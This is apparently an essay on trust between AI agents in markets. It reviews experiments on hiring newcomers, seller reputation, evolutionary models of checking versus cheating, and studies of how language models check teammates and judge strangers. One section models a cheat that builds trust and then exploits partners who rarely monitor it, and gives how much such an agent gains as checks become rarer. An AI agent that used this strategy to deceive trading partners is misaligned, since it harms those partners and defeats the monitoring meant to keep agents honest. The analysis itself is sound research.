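The trust game suggests when loyalty becomes too expensive. Suppose a supplier the agent knows is honest charges 9 for goods worth 10 to the agent, while strangers charge 8. Staying with the supplier earns 1 every time. Checking a stranger first earns 2*h* − 0.5 on average, where *h* is the share of strangers who are honest, so switching earns more once *h* passes 75%. This trade-off is the same for software and people. Yamagishi's comparison of Japan and the United States, by contrast, concerns how societies teach people to treat outsiders, which has no obvious counterpart among agents.

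### What is a first job worth to a newcomer?

The best evidence that buyers give newcomers too few chances comes from oDesk, an online freelance marketplace. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) invited low-wage data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job. Of the 3,767 who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and used the rest as a comparison group. About three quarters of those she hired had never had a job on the site.

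Pallais gave each hired worker who returned the data or logged any hours a public rating from one to five, based on speed, accuracy and punctuality. In one half of the hired group, she also gave workers rated at least three a standard comment saying they had been a pleasure to work with. In the other half, she gave those rated at least four a detailed comment on their performance. She then tracked everybody's later work on the site, excluding her own job.

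| Worker's history and treatment | Found work within two months | Average earnings in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, not hired | 12% | $10 |
| Novice, hired, standard comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced, not hired | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced, hired, standard comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced, hired, detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

One ordinary job with a rating nearly tripled novices' earnings. It made no significant difference to experienced workers, who already had a public record. Experienced workers benefited only from a detailed comment, while novices gained about as much from a less detailed one.

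Pallais also tested whether workers benefited from the information in their ratings or just from being hired. Other employers could see that she had hired someone as soon as the job began, but they couldn't see the rating until nine to eleven days later. While only the hiring was visible, the hired workers got no more outside jobs than the comparison group. In the week after their ratings appeared, they got significantly more. But among workers with high ratings, a comment revealing a missed deadline cut earnings over the next two months by about $35.

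Employers had good reason to be wary of novices. About 18% of the people Pallais hired neither returned the file nor logged any hours. Of those who returned it, 30% got more than a third of the cells wrong. Each hire cost her $16.64 on average. Six months later, hired workers had earned about $66 more than the comparison group, but an ordinary employer would have received none of that money. More than half of the firms on oDesk only ever offered one job, so most could not expect to profit from finding a good worker.

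The novices' gains seem to have come at little expense to other workers. Pallais compared the site's 74 job categories before and after the experiment and found that employment rose more in those where she had hired more people, by about 950 hours a week in total. That is close to the roughly 1,010 extra hours her hires were working. She estimates that workers earned about $52,000 from the additional employment over six months and that firms gained about $2,800. After subtracting the value of everybody's time, the market's net gain was at least $2,700, even though the data entry itself was useless.

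That last estimate is much less secure than the effect on the novices themselves, which rests on random hiring. Pallais did not assign jobs to categories at random, so the estimate assumes that the categories would otherwise have followed their earlier trends. It also leaves out gains and losses outside oDesk.

Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) report in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few new freelancers work for less to get their first job, although in theory they could. The workers they surveyed believed that employers read a low wage as a sign of low quality, and many were unsure of their own ability. Agents selling services may not share this self-doubt, but any seller whose quality buyers can't observe can reasonably fear that a low price will suggest low quality.

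Pallais's result should carry over to agents better than most findings about people, because employers and workers on oDesk never met in person and the result depends on what buyers can see in a record. A trial might also be far cheaper for agents, since it could take seconds instead of ten hours, and it could inform buyers about every copy of the same system.

However, a record only helps if it is accurate and still describes the seller. Pallais measured each worker's performance herself, whereas ordinary employers on the site gave 64% of low-wage data-entry workers a perfect five. An agent's operator can also replace the underlying model after the first good review. The experiment therefore supports paying for trials of newcomers only if the trials show how well they perform.

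### How one seller drives away other sellers' customers

A bad first purchase can harm sellers who had nothing to do with it. "The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets" (2015), by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, uses eBay's internal records to show that buyers who had a poor experience were less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again. They judged the whole marketplace by a single seller, who bore only a small part of the resulting loss.

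The researchers needed a better measure of quality than eBay's public scores, because sellers' average share of positive ratings was above 99%. Unhappy buyers often leave no rating, so the researchers divided each seller's positive ratings by its total number of sales. Sellers whose public scores looked identical differed widely on this measure, and customers of the worse sellers were less likely to return to eBay.

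Buyers and sellers had still chosen each other, so Nosko and Tadelis also ran an experiment. For a random group of buyers, eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers who did well on the new measure. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. This is good evidence that seller quality affects whether buyers stay, though it comes from one platform and doesn't separate fraud from late parcels and poor descriptions.

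A purely statistical agent can leave a market after bad purchases, just as a person might out of emotion. Suppose an agent's belief has the weight of ten past purchases, nine of them honest, so it expects 90% of sellers to be honest. If the next two sellers cheat it, its estimate falls to nine out of twelve, or 75%. That is below the 80% it needs to buy unchecked, so if it can't check sellers, it stops buying. It then receives no more evidence, like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants, and every honest seller it would have met loses a sale. An agent with a hundred past purchases, ninety of them honest, would still estimate 88% after the same two losses and keep buying.

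Agents that share their purchase histories should therefore be less likely to abandon a market because of a few bad sellers. They can also blame the particular seller, as long as it keeps the same identity. If cheats can return under new names, buyers can learn only that newcomers are risky, and honest newcomers lose sales as a result.

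## Does a habit of trusting strangers survive competition from cheats?

A market that is mostly honest today may not stay that way, because buyers and sellers change their behaviour to make more money. If agents that trust strangers lose money, their principals will replace them or change their settings. If cheating earns more than honest selling, more sellers will cheat. Economists and biologists study this with evolutionary game models, in which strategies that earn more become more common.

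### How strategies spread

An evolutionary model starts with a population in which each agent follows a simple rule, such as always buying without checking. The agents meet at random, play the game and collect their payoffs. Some then compare their earnings with another agent's and may copy that agent's rule if it earned more. This changes the mix of rules, which changes how much each rule earns in the next round. Occasionally an agent tries a different rule at random, so a rule that has died out can return. The process continues until the mix settles or starts to repeat.

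Agents in such a model don't need foresight. *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* (Macy, 1998) distinguishes two ways past results shape behaviour. Successful rules can spread from one agent to another, or a single agent can use a rule more often because it has worked. AI agents can change in both ways, since developers can copy a successful design and train an agent on the results of its own deals.

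### Why blind trust destroys itself

Suppose every buyer in the trust game buys without checking, and 99% of sellers are honest. Buyers gain 1.9 on average, so they have no reason to change. But an honest seller earns 2 from each sale and a cheat earns 6. If each kind of seller grows in proportion to its earnings, the number of cheats per honest seller triples with every round of copying. The honest share falls from 99% to 97%, then 92%, then 79%, at which point the average buyer loses money. Buyers now do better by refusing to deal than by trusting, so refusal spreads and trade stops.

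Starting with fewer cheats only delays the collapse. If one seller in a million cheated at first, buyers would be losing money after 12 rounds.

*Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* derives the same outcome for a game in which chance decides which of two players goes first and chooses whether to trust the other. If the first player refuses, both get a small reward. If the first player trusts and the second cooperates, both get a larger one, but the second player gets the most by cheating. When the first player knows nothing about the second, the population evolves never to trust, even though everybody would earn more if they all trusted and cooperated.

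Trust can collapse even when agents don't copy each other blindly. In *Public Good Contributions, Signalling, and the Evolution of Trust*, Guttman models sellers who choose rationally but differ in how much they dislike cheating. Guttman draws on earlier work by Werner Güth to explain that honest types eventually die out unless buyers can see some sign, even a weak one, of a seller's type.

A check can provide the missing information, even if the buyer has to pay for it. According to the literature review in *An Evolutionary Game Model with Punishment and Protection to Promote Trust*, McNamara and colleagues showed that costly information about past behaviour can promote both trust and trustworthiness.

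### The balance between checking and cheating

In the trust game, checks protect honest sellers by reducing what cheats earn. If a share *q* of buyers check and the rest buy without checking, a cheat earns 6(1 − *q*) on average from each buyer it meets, while an honest seller still earns 2. The two earn the same when *q* is two thirds, so honest sellers spread if more buyers than that check, and cheats spread if fewer do.

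At the 93.75% threshold, buyers do equally well whether or not they check, because the 0.5 saved by skipping a check equals the average loss to cheats (6.25% of 8). The market is therefore in balance when two thirds of buyers check and 93.75% of sellers are honest. Some cheating always remains, because if every seller were honest, buyers would stop paying for checks and cheating would become profitable again.

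At the balance point, the share of cheats equals the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents. Cutting the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the share of cheats from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Buyers still check two-thirds of the time, because that rate depends only on what sellers earn. A buyer's average gain rises from 1.375 to about 1.69. A little over half of this improvement comes from the lower cost of checks, and the rest comes from meeting fewer cheats.

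Changes in sellers' payoffs alter how often buyers check but not the share of cheats. If a cheat could make 20 from each victim, 90% of buyers would have to check. If honest sellers made 3 per sale instead of 2, only half would have to check. Researchers who measure trust by counting inspections should therefore be careful about what they infer, because two markets can have the same rate of checking even though one has twice as many cheats.

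The two-thirds rate also depends on checks never missing a cheat. If a check catches only 80% of cheats, about 83% of buyers have to check. If it catches fewer than two thirds, cheats earn more than honest sellers even when every buyer checks. At a detection rate of 60%, for example, a cheat earns 2.4. Cheats then multiply until buyers stop dealing with strangers.

A market can also stay stuck with no trade. If fewer than 25% of sellers are honest, buyers lose money even if they check, so they refuse to trade. Honest sellers and cheats then both earn nothing, so honest sellers have no advantage that would help them spread. The market recovers only if something else brings in enough honest sellers to make checking worthwhile.

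### Why the market may keep swinging

Buyers and sellers react to each other with a delay, so the market may circle the balance point without settling there. If 99% of sellers are honest and half of buyers check, the checks cost more than they save, so buyers start to drop them. But cheats already earn 3, compared with 2 for honest sellers, and they multiply faster as checks become rarer.

Buyers start checking again once cheats exceed 6.25% of sellers, and more of them check for as long as cheats stay above that level. The share of cheats keeps growing until two thirds of buyers are checking, then starts to fall. By the time it drops below 6.25%, well over two thirds of buyers are checking. Buyers then begin to drop their checks, and the cycle repeats.

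In the standard equations, where each rule grows in proportion to its advantage, the market repeats this loop forever. The average over a whole loop equals the balance point, but a buyer that arrives at a bad moment may meet many more cheats than average. A market with few cheats and few checks may look healthy just before a wave of fraud.

The swings would disappear if buyers always knew the share of honest sellers and adjusted at once. Every buyer would check whenever the share was below 93.75%, driving cheats out, and stop whenever it was higher, letting them back in. The share would settle near 93.75%.

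A safe alternative to dealing with strangers can keep the market from reaching this balance, though it doesn't change the balance itself. For the loyal customer in the earlier example, checking strangers is worthwhile only when more than 75% of them are honest, compared with 25% for a buyer who has no known supplier. If 60% are honest and there is no known supplier, buyers check strangers, honest sellers earn more than cheats, and the market improves. With a known supplier, buyers stay where they are and honest newcomers earn no more than cheats, so the open market doesn't recover, even though each buyer is making the best choice for itself.

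### Trust that grows with a partner

In the trust game, the check happens before the purchase, and the two sides never meet again. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, model partners who deal with each other repeatedly and can choose to monitor each other less. They measure trust as reduced monitoring, so two agents who cooperate while checking each other's every move do so without trust.

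Five strategies compete in the game. In each round, both partners choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns *T*, the temptation, and the cooperator gets *S*. Players can't tell from a partner's action alone whether it cooperated, just as a buyer may receive goods without knowing whether they are fake. Finding out costs ε, the monitoring cost.

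| Strategy | What the agent does | When it pays for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always cheat | Cheats whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner has cooperated often enough, then cooperates and checks only occasionally | Every round at first, then with probability *p* |
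| Trust-based cheating | Cooperates until it has built up trust, then always cheats | Only while it is building trust |

The trusting agent starts by playing tit-for-tat and subtracts the number of times its partner has cheated from the number of times it has cooperated. Once the difference reaches a threshold, θ, the agent stops playing tit-for-tat and checks its partner less often. If a later check reveals that the partner has cheated, the agent goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

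Trust-based cheating is the obvious way to exploit such an agent. Over *r* rounds, of which *n* = *r* − θ come after the threshold, the cheat earns on average

[θ(1 − ε) + *T*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p*] / *r*

per round. The first term is what it earns while building trust. The second is the temptation multiplied by the average number of rounds in which it can cheat before a check exposes it.

With 50 rounds, a threshold of 3, a monitoring cost of 0.25 and a temptation of 2, the cheat earns 2.25 while building trust. If its partner then checks 25% of the time, the cheat gets away with about four rounds of cheating, worth 8, for a total of 10.25, or about 0.21 per round. If the partner checks only 4% of the time, the cheat can exploit it for about 21 rounds and has a 15% chance of never being caught. The table gives average earnings per round, including the victim's if it loses 1 each time the cheat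 exploits it.

| | Partner checks 25% of the time | Partner checks 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two trusting agents | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Cheat that first builds trust | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| The cheat's victim | −0.25 | −0.51 |

Checking less often gains two trusting agents only 0.05 per round, but it more than quadruples what a cheat can take. The cheat still earns slightly less than the trusting agents, so it doesn't spread among them. If checks fell below about 3.5%, the cheat would earn more.

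The formula's result also depends on how many times the partners meet. When agents check 25% of the time, two trusting agents outearn the cheat only if they meet at least 11 times. When agents check 4% of the time, they must meet at least 45 times. About half of the addresses in ASPERN's payment records paid only once. Many agents would therefore never meet the same seller even 11 times.

In the model, a victim that catches the cheat oddly keeps monitoring it for the rest of the 50 rounds, and this monitoring accounts for most of the victim's loss at the 25% rate. An agent in an open market could leave instead, which would reduce its average loss from 0.25 to about 0.04 per round. A cheat that had to find a new victim every time might also earn less than it does in the model, but only if it couldn't find one quickly.

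### When trust raises cooperation

Perret and colleagues let the five strategies compete in a population of 100 agents that copy each other. An agent has a 52.5% chance of copying a strategy that earns 1 more per round than its own, and a 47.5% chance of copying one that earns 1 less. Worse strategies can therefore spread by luck, so the researchers calculate the share of time the population spends using each strategy.

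They did this for three kinds of game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by cheating whatever its partner does, like a seller in the trust game. In a Snowdrift game, an agent would like its partner to do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, but an agent may not be sure that its partner will.

Trust made the most difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players earn only 0.75 per round when monitoring costs 0.25, because they monitor every round. Tit-for-tat declined as the cost of monitoring rose, and trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy at intermediate costs. At high costs, unconditional cheating took over most of the time. Still, the population always cooperated more when the two trust-based strategies were available than when they weren't, although one of them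 is designed only to exploit the other.

In the other two games, trust-based cooperation was also common but had little effect on how much agents cooperated. Agents that always cooperate do well in these games and lose none of their payoff to monitoring. In a Stag Hunt, careful strategies help cooperation get started, and unconditional cooperators then replace them.

The results change when agents sometimes cheat by mistake. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other. A trusting agent overlooks most mistakes because it doesn't check most moves. Trust-based strategies raised cooperation in all three games at error rates of up to 10%, and the benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma was greatest at about 2–3%. Trust-based cooperation became less common as errors increased, but it was still widespread at 5%.

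Reducing the checking rate from 25% to 4% raised cooperation in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games and lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent should therefore check less often when its partner has little to gain from cheating. Two agents that only need to agree on a delivery time are in something like a Stag Hunt, but an agent that pays in advance gives its partner a reason to cheat, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

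The strategy that survives in this model takes one small risk with a stranger and then watches the stranger closely. Its success is evidence for checking partners less once they have behaved well, but much weaker evidence for generalized trust. Perret and colleagues also fixed the threshold and the checking rate in advance. If these could evolve, agents might check less and less while cheats were rare, as buyers do in the trust game, until cheats returned. The researchers suggest letting both evolve in future work and allowing agents to regain lost trust.

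### What happens when sellers evolve separately

Both partners in that model have the same choices, whereas buyers and sellers have different ones. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) apply reduced monitoring to separate populations of AI users and developers. Developers provide either safe or unsafe systems, and safe ones cost them more. Users can always adopt, never adopt, play tit-for-tat or follow one of two rules that reduce monitoring. Under the first rule, a user monitors less after three good experiences in a row. Under the second, a user stops adopting after three bad ones in a row and then checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

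In the main example, a user and a developer meet ten times. The user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, but the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1, so penalties alone don't make safety worthwhile.

When the monitoring cost was low, users who gave up on bad developers became the most common kind, and all developers switched to safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, users and developers cycled as they did in the trust game. Users became less vigilant, developers took advantage, vigilant users returned and developers improved again. At a cost of 1, monitoring was too costly for users, so they adopted every system. Developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users left the market.

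Bashir and colleagues identify three outcomes that can last. In the first, developers offer unsafe systems and users stay away, which can happen whenever those systems do users net harm. In the second, all users adopt safe systems without checking them, which lasts only if penalties exceed the cost of safety. In the third, everybody adopts unsafe systems, which requires weak penalties and systems that are still slightly better for users than nothing.

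This third outcome has a close equivalent in agents' purchases. Suppose a seller cuts corners but still leaves the buyer with a gain of 0.5, where an honest seller would leave 2. A buyer that checks and then refuses loses 0.5, so it is better off buying without checking. Honest sellers then get no reward for their extra effort, and corner-cutting takes over. Checks help against poor quality only if the buyer can then easily find a better seller. A seller of slightly stale data may therefore be harder to get rid of than one that takes the money and delivers nothing.

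Developers in this model are either safe or unsafe for the whole relationship. None behaves well for three rounds and then cheats, the strategy that makes rare checks dangerous in Perret and colleagues' model. So the favourable results for users who relax after three good experiences probably overstate how safe it is to relax.

### Can strangers recognise honesty without a record?

Checks and repeated dealings take time, and may not be possible with a stranger. Macy and Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation between Strangers*, used computer simulations to study whether trust could develop without formal or informal controls. Their agents meet once, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that either can refuse to play. The agents can judge strangers by projection, expecting others to share their own intentions, or by detection, looking for telltale signs of character.

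Nobody tells the agents what the signs mean. As Macy describes it, they have to develop a shared understanding from the results of their encounters, and a sign is useful only once enough nearby agents read it the same way. Under some conditions, trust in strangers did evolve, beginning between neighbours and then spreading to outsiders through weak ties, the occasional contacts between groups. The outcome depended on how much agents earned by refusing to play and how much they dealt with neighbours.

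Open markets for agents fit the second condition poorly. Buyers that compare every offer have no neighbourhood in which a shared understanding could grow, although agents on the same platform might form something like one. Agents can also fake signs of honesty more easily than people, who may blush when lying, because a dishonest agent can copy an honest agent's wording and manner with almost no effort.

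In Guttman's model, sellers can signal honesty by contributing to a public good. Dishonest sellers can contribute too, but when honest types are rare enough, they do so less often than honest sellers. The signal works because members of the community know each other's full history, which strangers in an open market usually don't, so it is closer to a reputation system than to a way of trusting someone unknown.

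Simulations of this kind also need independent repetition. *Evolution of cooperation with strangers 1.3.0*, a published program built on similar ideas, produces cooperation when agents can withdraw and learn which symbols indicate trustworthiness. But Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, could not reproduce a later model by Macy and Yoshimichi Sato about trust in Japan and the United States. That model differs from the one by Macy and Skvoretz, but the failure is a reason not to rely on a single simulation. The balance between checking and cheating is more secure because anybody can derive it from the payoffs, though it is only as realistic as those payoffs.

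### Which kinds of learning fit AI agents?

Models based on copying assume that agents can see what others earn. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption unrealistic in many settings and report an experiment in which imitation explained about 62% of people's strategy choices. A developer can see how all its own agents perform but rarely knows what a rival's agents earn.

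Sellers may also learn faster than buyers, because a cheating seller can measure its profit at once, while a buyer's principal may not notice a poor deal, as happened in Project Deal. Principals will therefore be slow to replace credulous agents, which gives cheats longer to exploit them.

An agent that learns from its own results, which Zheng and colleagues call reinforcement learning, doesn't need to see other agents' earnings. In one study they describe, two simulated players took turns trusting and being trusted. The players learned to trust each other and to honour that trust if they changed their estimates slowly and gave enough weight to future rewards. But each player always had the same partner, so the result supports trust in a known partner, not in strangers.

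Bashir and colleagues also ran their model with 100 users and 100 developers that each kept a running estimate of what every strategy earned. These agents usually chose the strategy with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried another at random. When they experimented in 10% of rounds instead of 1%, 56% of developers still provided safe systems at a monitoring cost of 2. When they instead updated their estimates four times as fast, every developer had become unsafe by the time the monitoring cost reached 1.5. Users who learned fast soon noticed that checking safe developers wasted money, so they stopped doing the checks that had kept developers honest. A company that trains its agents to cut any check that has recently found nothing could cause the same problem.

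The models are least suited to central updates, because most assume that agents change one at a time, whereas a developer can update all its agents together. If it gives every agent the rule that currently earns the most, they will all start or stop checking at once. The market could then swing much more widely than if buyers changed one by one.

A developer that controls every buyer in the trust game can also drive out cheats, which no single buyer can do. If each buyer checks a random 67% of purchases, just above the two-thirds rate, cheats earn slightly less than honest sellers and gradually disappear. The buyers' average gain then approaches 1.665, compared with 1.375 at the balance point, because they check about as often but meet almost no cheats.

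The developer would have to keep paying for checks that almost never find anything, and it would need a large share of the market. If it controlled 80% of buyers and the rest never checked, its agents would have to check about 84% of their purchases to make cheating unprofitable. With less than two thirds of buyers, even checking every purchase wouldn't be enough. A developer with 5% of buyers has almost no effect on what cheats earn, so it will do better to stop checking whenever more than 93.75% of sellers are honest.

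## Do today's AI agents trust other agents too much or too little?

Some of the language models behind today's AI agents trust other agents too little and pay for checks that aren't worth the price. Others trust too much, taking the first offer they get or believing fake reviews. The agents in evolutionary models follow a few simple rules, but nobody wrote down a language model's rule for trusting strangers, so researchers have to infer it from how the model behaves in games and simulated markets.

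### How models stop checking a reliable teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often a model pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents try to escape from a room, and they succeed if one of them submits the right four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to only one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can submit a password, pass, or pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, and if no agent submits a password, the game kills one at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps any it has left if it escapes.

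Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. For comparison, Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games. This version meets its teammates as strangers every time, so its rate of checking is the experiment's closest measure of a default. The table shows the three agents' combined number of checks per game.

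| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85% when the teammate was always right. The two smaller models cut theirs much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The effect of one wrong answer at the start varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as if it had no memory, despite ten correct games in a row, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect teammate.

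Models also differed in which teammates they checked after the early mistake. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had made it, up from 7% without memory. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the whole team. In a market, spreading checks this way would hurt honest sellers when another seller behaved badly, as happened on eBay.

Two mistakes close together did more lasting damage to trust than two far apart. Sonnet directed 57% of its later checks at a teammate that was wrong in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when the mistakes came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely differed between the two cases. Longer memory can also reduce trust. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes language-model agents that cooperated less when they could recall more of their past play.

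GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins under every pattern of mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the fewest. Flash's agents checked constantly, but they survived only 44% of the time when the teammate made mistakes. They died mostly through indecision, with 99% of deaths coming in rounds when nobody submitted a password and 1% from submitting a wrong one.

But the rules of the game make indecision deadly, whereas a buyer that turns down a stranger in a market loses only the gain from that deal. The samples are also small, at five runs for each model with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of mistakes. And because the fourth agent was a teammate with nothing to gain from its occasional wrong answers, the game measures confidence in a partner's competence more than in its honesty.

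### Which checks are worth paying for?

Chen's results show how checking changes with experience, but not how much checking would be right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 short scenarios with exact odds and costs so they could calculate the best choice at every step. They had seven models make three decisions in each scenario.

In one scenario, an agent must complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. It can give each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always works. A failed job costs 4, 8 or 12, and the backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of work. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%, so an untested partner succeeds 72% of the time.

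Giving the partner the first job costs 1.12 on average (28% of 4), which is less than using the backup. The result is also evidence of the partner's skill at X. If the job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting that skill to good or bad by coin toss, which lowers the chance that the partner is good at X to 72.5%. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of completing the last job. Trusting it with that job costs 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup's 3.5.

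If the first job fails, the partner has only a 51% chance of completing the last one. Trusting it would then cost 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of job Y makes no difference, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

Following this plan costs 6.63 on average. An agent that buys the backup for the first job pays 7.54. It overpays for that job, and because it learns nothing about the partner, its best choice for the last job is to buy the backup again.

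The next table gives the share of scenarios in which each model made all three decisions correctly, followed by the results of two narrower tests.

| Model | All three decisions right | Needless checks bought (of 32) | Useful checks skipped (of 42) | Accepted a small cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
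| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores partly reflect formatting, because the program couldn't read some of their answers and counted those as errors. Each model also played each scenario only once.

The figures on checks come from 74 scenarios in which a model could test one of two partners before work began. Six of the seven models bought tests that cost more than they saved, though DeepSeek did so much less often than Sonnet. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have led to a better decision. A check is useless for the same reason to a buyer in the trust game who would refuse to deal with the seller whatever the result.

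These mistakes were frequent but often added little to the total cost. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. This raised their expected total cost from 10.01 to 10.26, or about 2.5%. Haiku checked too much in some cases and too little in others, skipping eight tests that were worth buying.

The last column covers scenarios in which an agent does better overall by accepting a slightly higher cost now to learn about a partner. For example, an agent with two advisers can reserve both of the routes they suggest, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one adviser reduces the expected cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68, because the agent learns whether that adviser was right. If it reserves both routes, it learns only whether at least one of them worked. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both.

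This is a private version of the newcomer problem. Some models skip the trial even though the agent itself would receive the whole benefit. An externality can't explain that, and paying agents for the benefit to others might not fix it.

Sonnet's mistakes also depended on how it could learn about its partner. It bought an explicit audit in all seven scenarios where that was the best choice, but it never made the best choice in seven matching scenarios where it could have learned about the partner from the ordinary results of the work.

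Better estimates of a partner's reliability don't fully solve the problem. Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. Luna then corrected four of its mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Part of their difficulty was turning a correct belief into a sensible decision.

### What do models expect from strangers?

Other researchers use a version of the Harvard experiment in which the sender starts with $10 and the experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on. Sending money is profitable only if the recipient returns more than a third of what it receives.

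Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models to predict what share a recipient would return. They showed each model five invented exchanges, asked for a prediction, and used it to generate the next five. After enough repetitions, the starting examples no longer affected the answers, which reflected the model's own expectations.

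The money sent is tripled, and human recipients return 37.2% of it on average, so a person who sends $10 gets back about $11.16. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to this human average, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less. A model that expects recipients to return less than 33.3% should send nothing, even though sending would be slightly profitable with an average person. GPT-4.1's predictions ranged from about 30% to 45% depending on how the researchers described the sender. Apparent warmth mattered far more than competence, and agents in an open market can freely describe themselves as warm.

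A model's expectations also depend on its training text. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles and reports. In one set, people mostly used AI assistants to help others, and in another they mostly used them to exploit others. The copy trained on the exploitation set predicted that strangers, including AI agents, would return less money, although the articles were about human users. The model's beliefs changed even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

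A good record didn't remove the effect. After seeing ten generous exchanges, the suspicious copy sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant with the same record. The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to both.

Suspicion worked better when a person had a bad record. After ten exchanges in which the person had returned very little, the suspicious copy of the model sent 8 cents, while the other copy sent $4.30. But when a random device had the same record, the suspicious copy sent it $7.19. The odds of getting money back were equally poor in both cases, so the model seems to have reacted to the person's presumed motives and ignored the odds.

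When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the suspicious copy again sent less to an unfamiliar person ($1.10, compared with $3.40), even though it expected slightly more back. Both copies expected to receive more than $12 if they sent the full $10, so by their own estimates they should have sent much more than they did.

A model's statements about trust are an equally poor guide to its behavior. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to build trust between two copies of the same model, for example through three turns of small talk. They then measured this trust by giving the model a questionnaire, offering it investments or trying to change its mind on a disputed question. Methods that raised trust on one of these measures often had little effect on another, or even lowered it.

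The same arguments persuaded the models more easily after small talk, so a dishonest agent could easily gain an advantage by being friendly first. The models also tended to invest a smaller share when the stakes were higher. In one of the three models, the average share fell from 58% to 33%. If the possible gain and loss grow in proportion, higher stakes don't change the share of honest partners needed to break even, but a principal who can't afford a large loss may still want this caution.

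### Do models trust copies of themselves?

Many agents in an open market will run on the same few models, so an agent may often deal with a copy of itself. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models cooperate differently when they do. In each round of their game, every player gets 10 points and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing, although the pair earns the most when both give everything.

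The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first two studies, the claim that it was playing itself was false. In the first study, most models contributed less to a supposed copy when told to value the common good, and more when told to be selfish. The average difference was as large as 4 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, the largest average difference was about 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally gave less to supposed copies.

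The third study used groups of four real copies. When Sonnet 4 had instructions to value the common good, it gave as much as 2.5 points more per round if it was told it was playing itself. In the first study, it gave less to a supposed copy when both players had those instructions. These results don't show a stable preference for copies. A seller's claim to run on the buyer's model is also easy to fake, so it would be a weak reason to trust the seller.

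### Do agents do what they announce?

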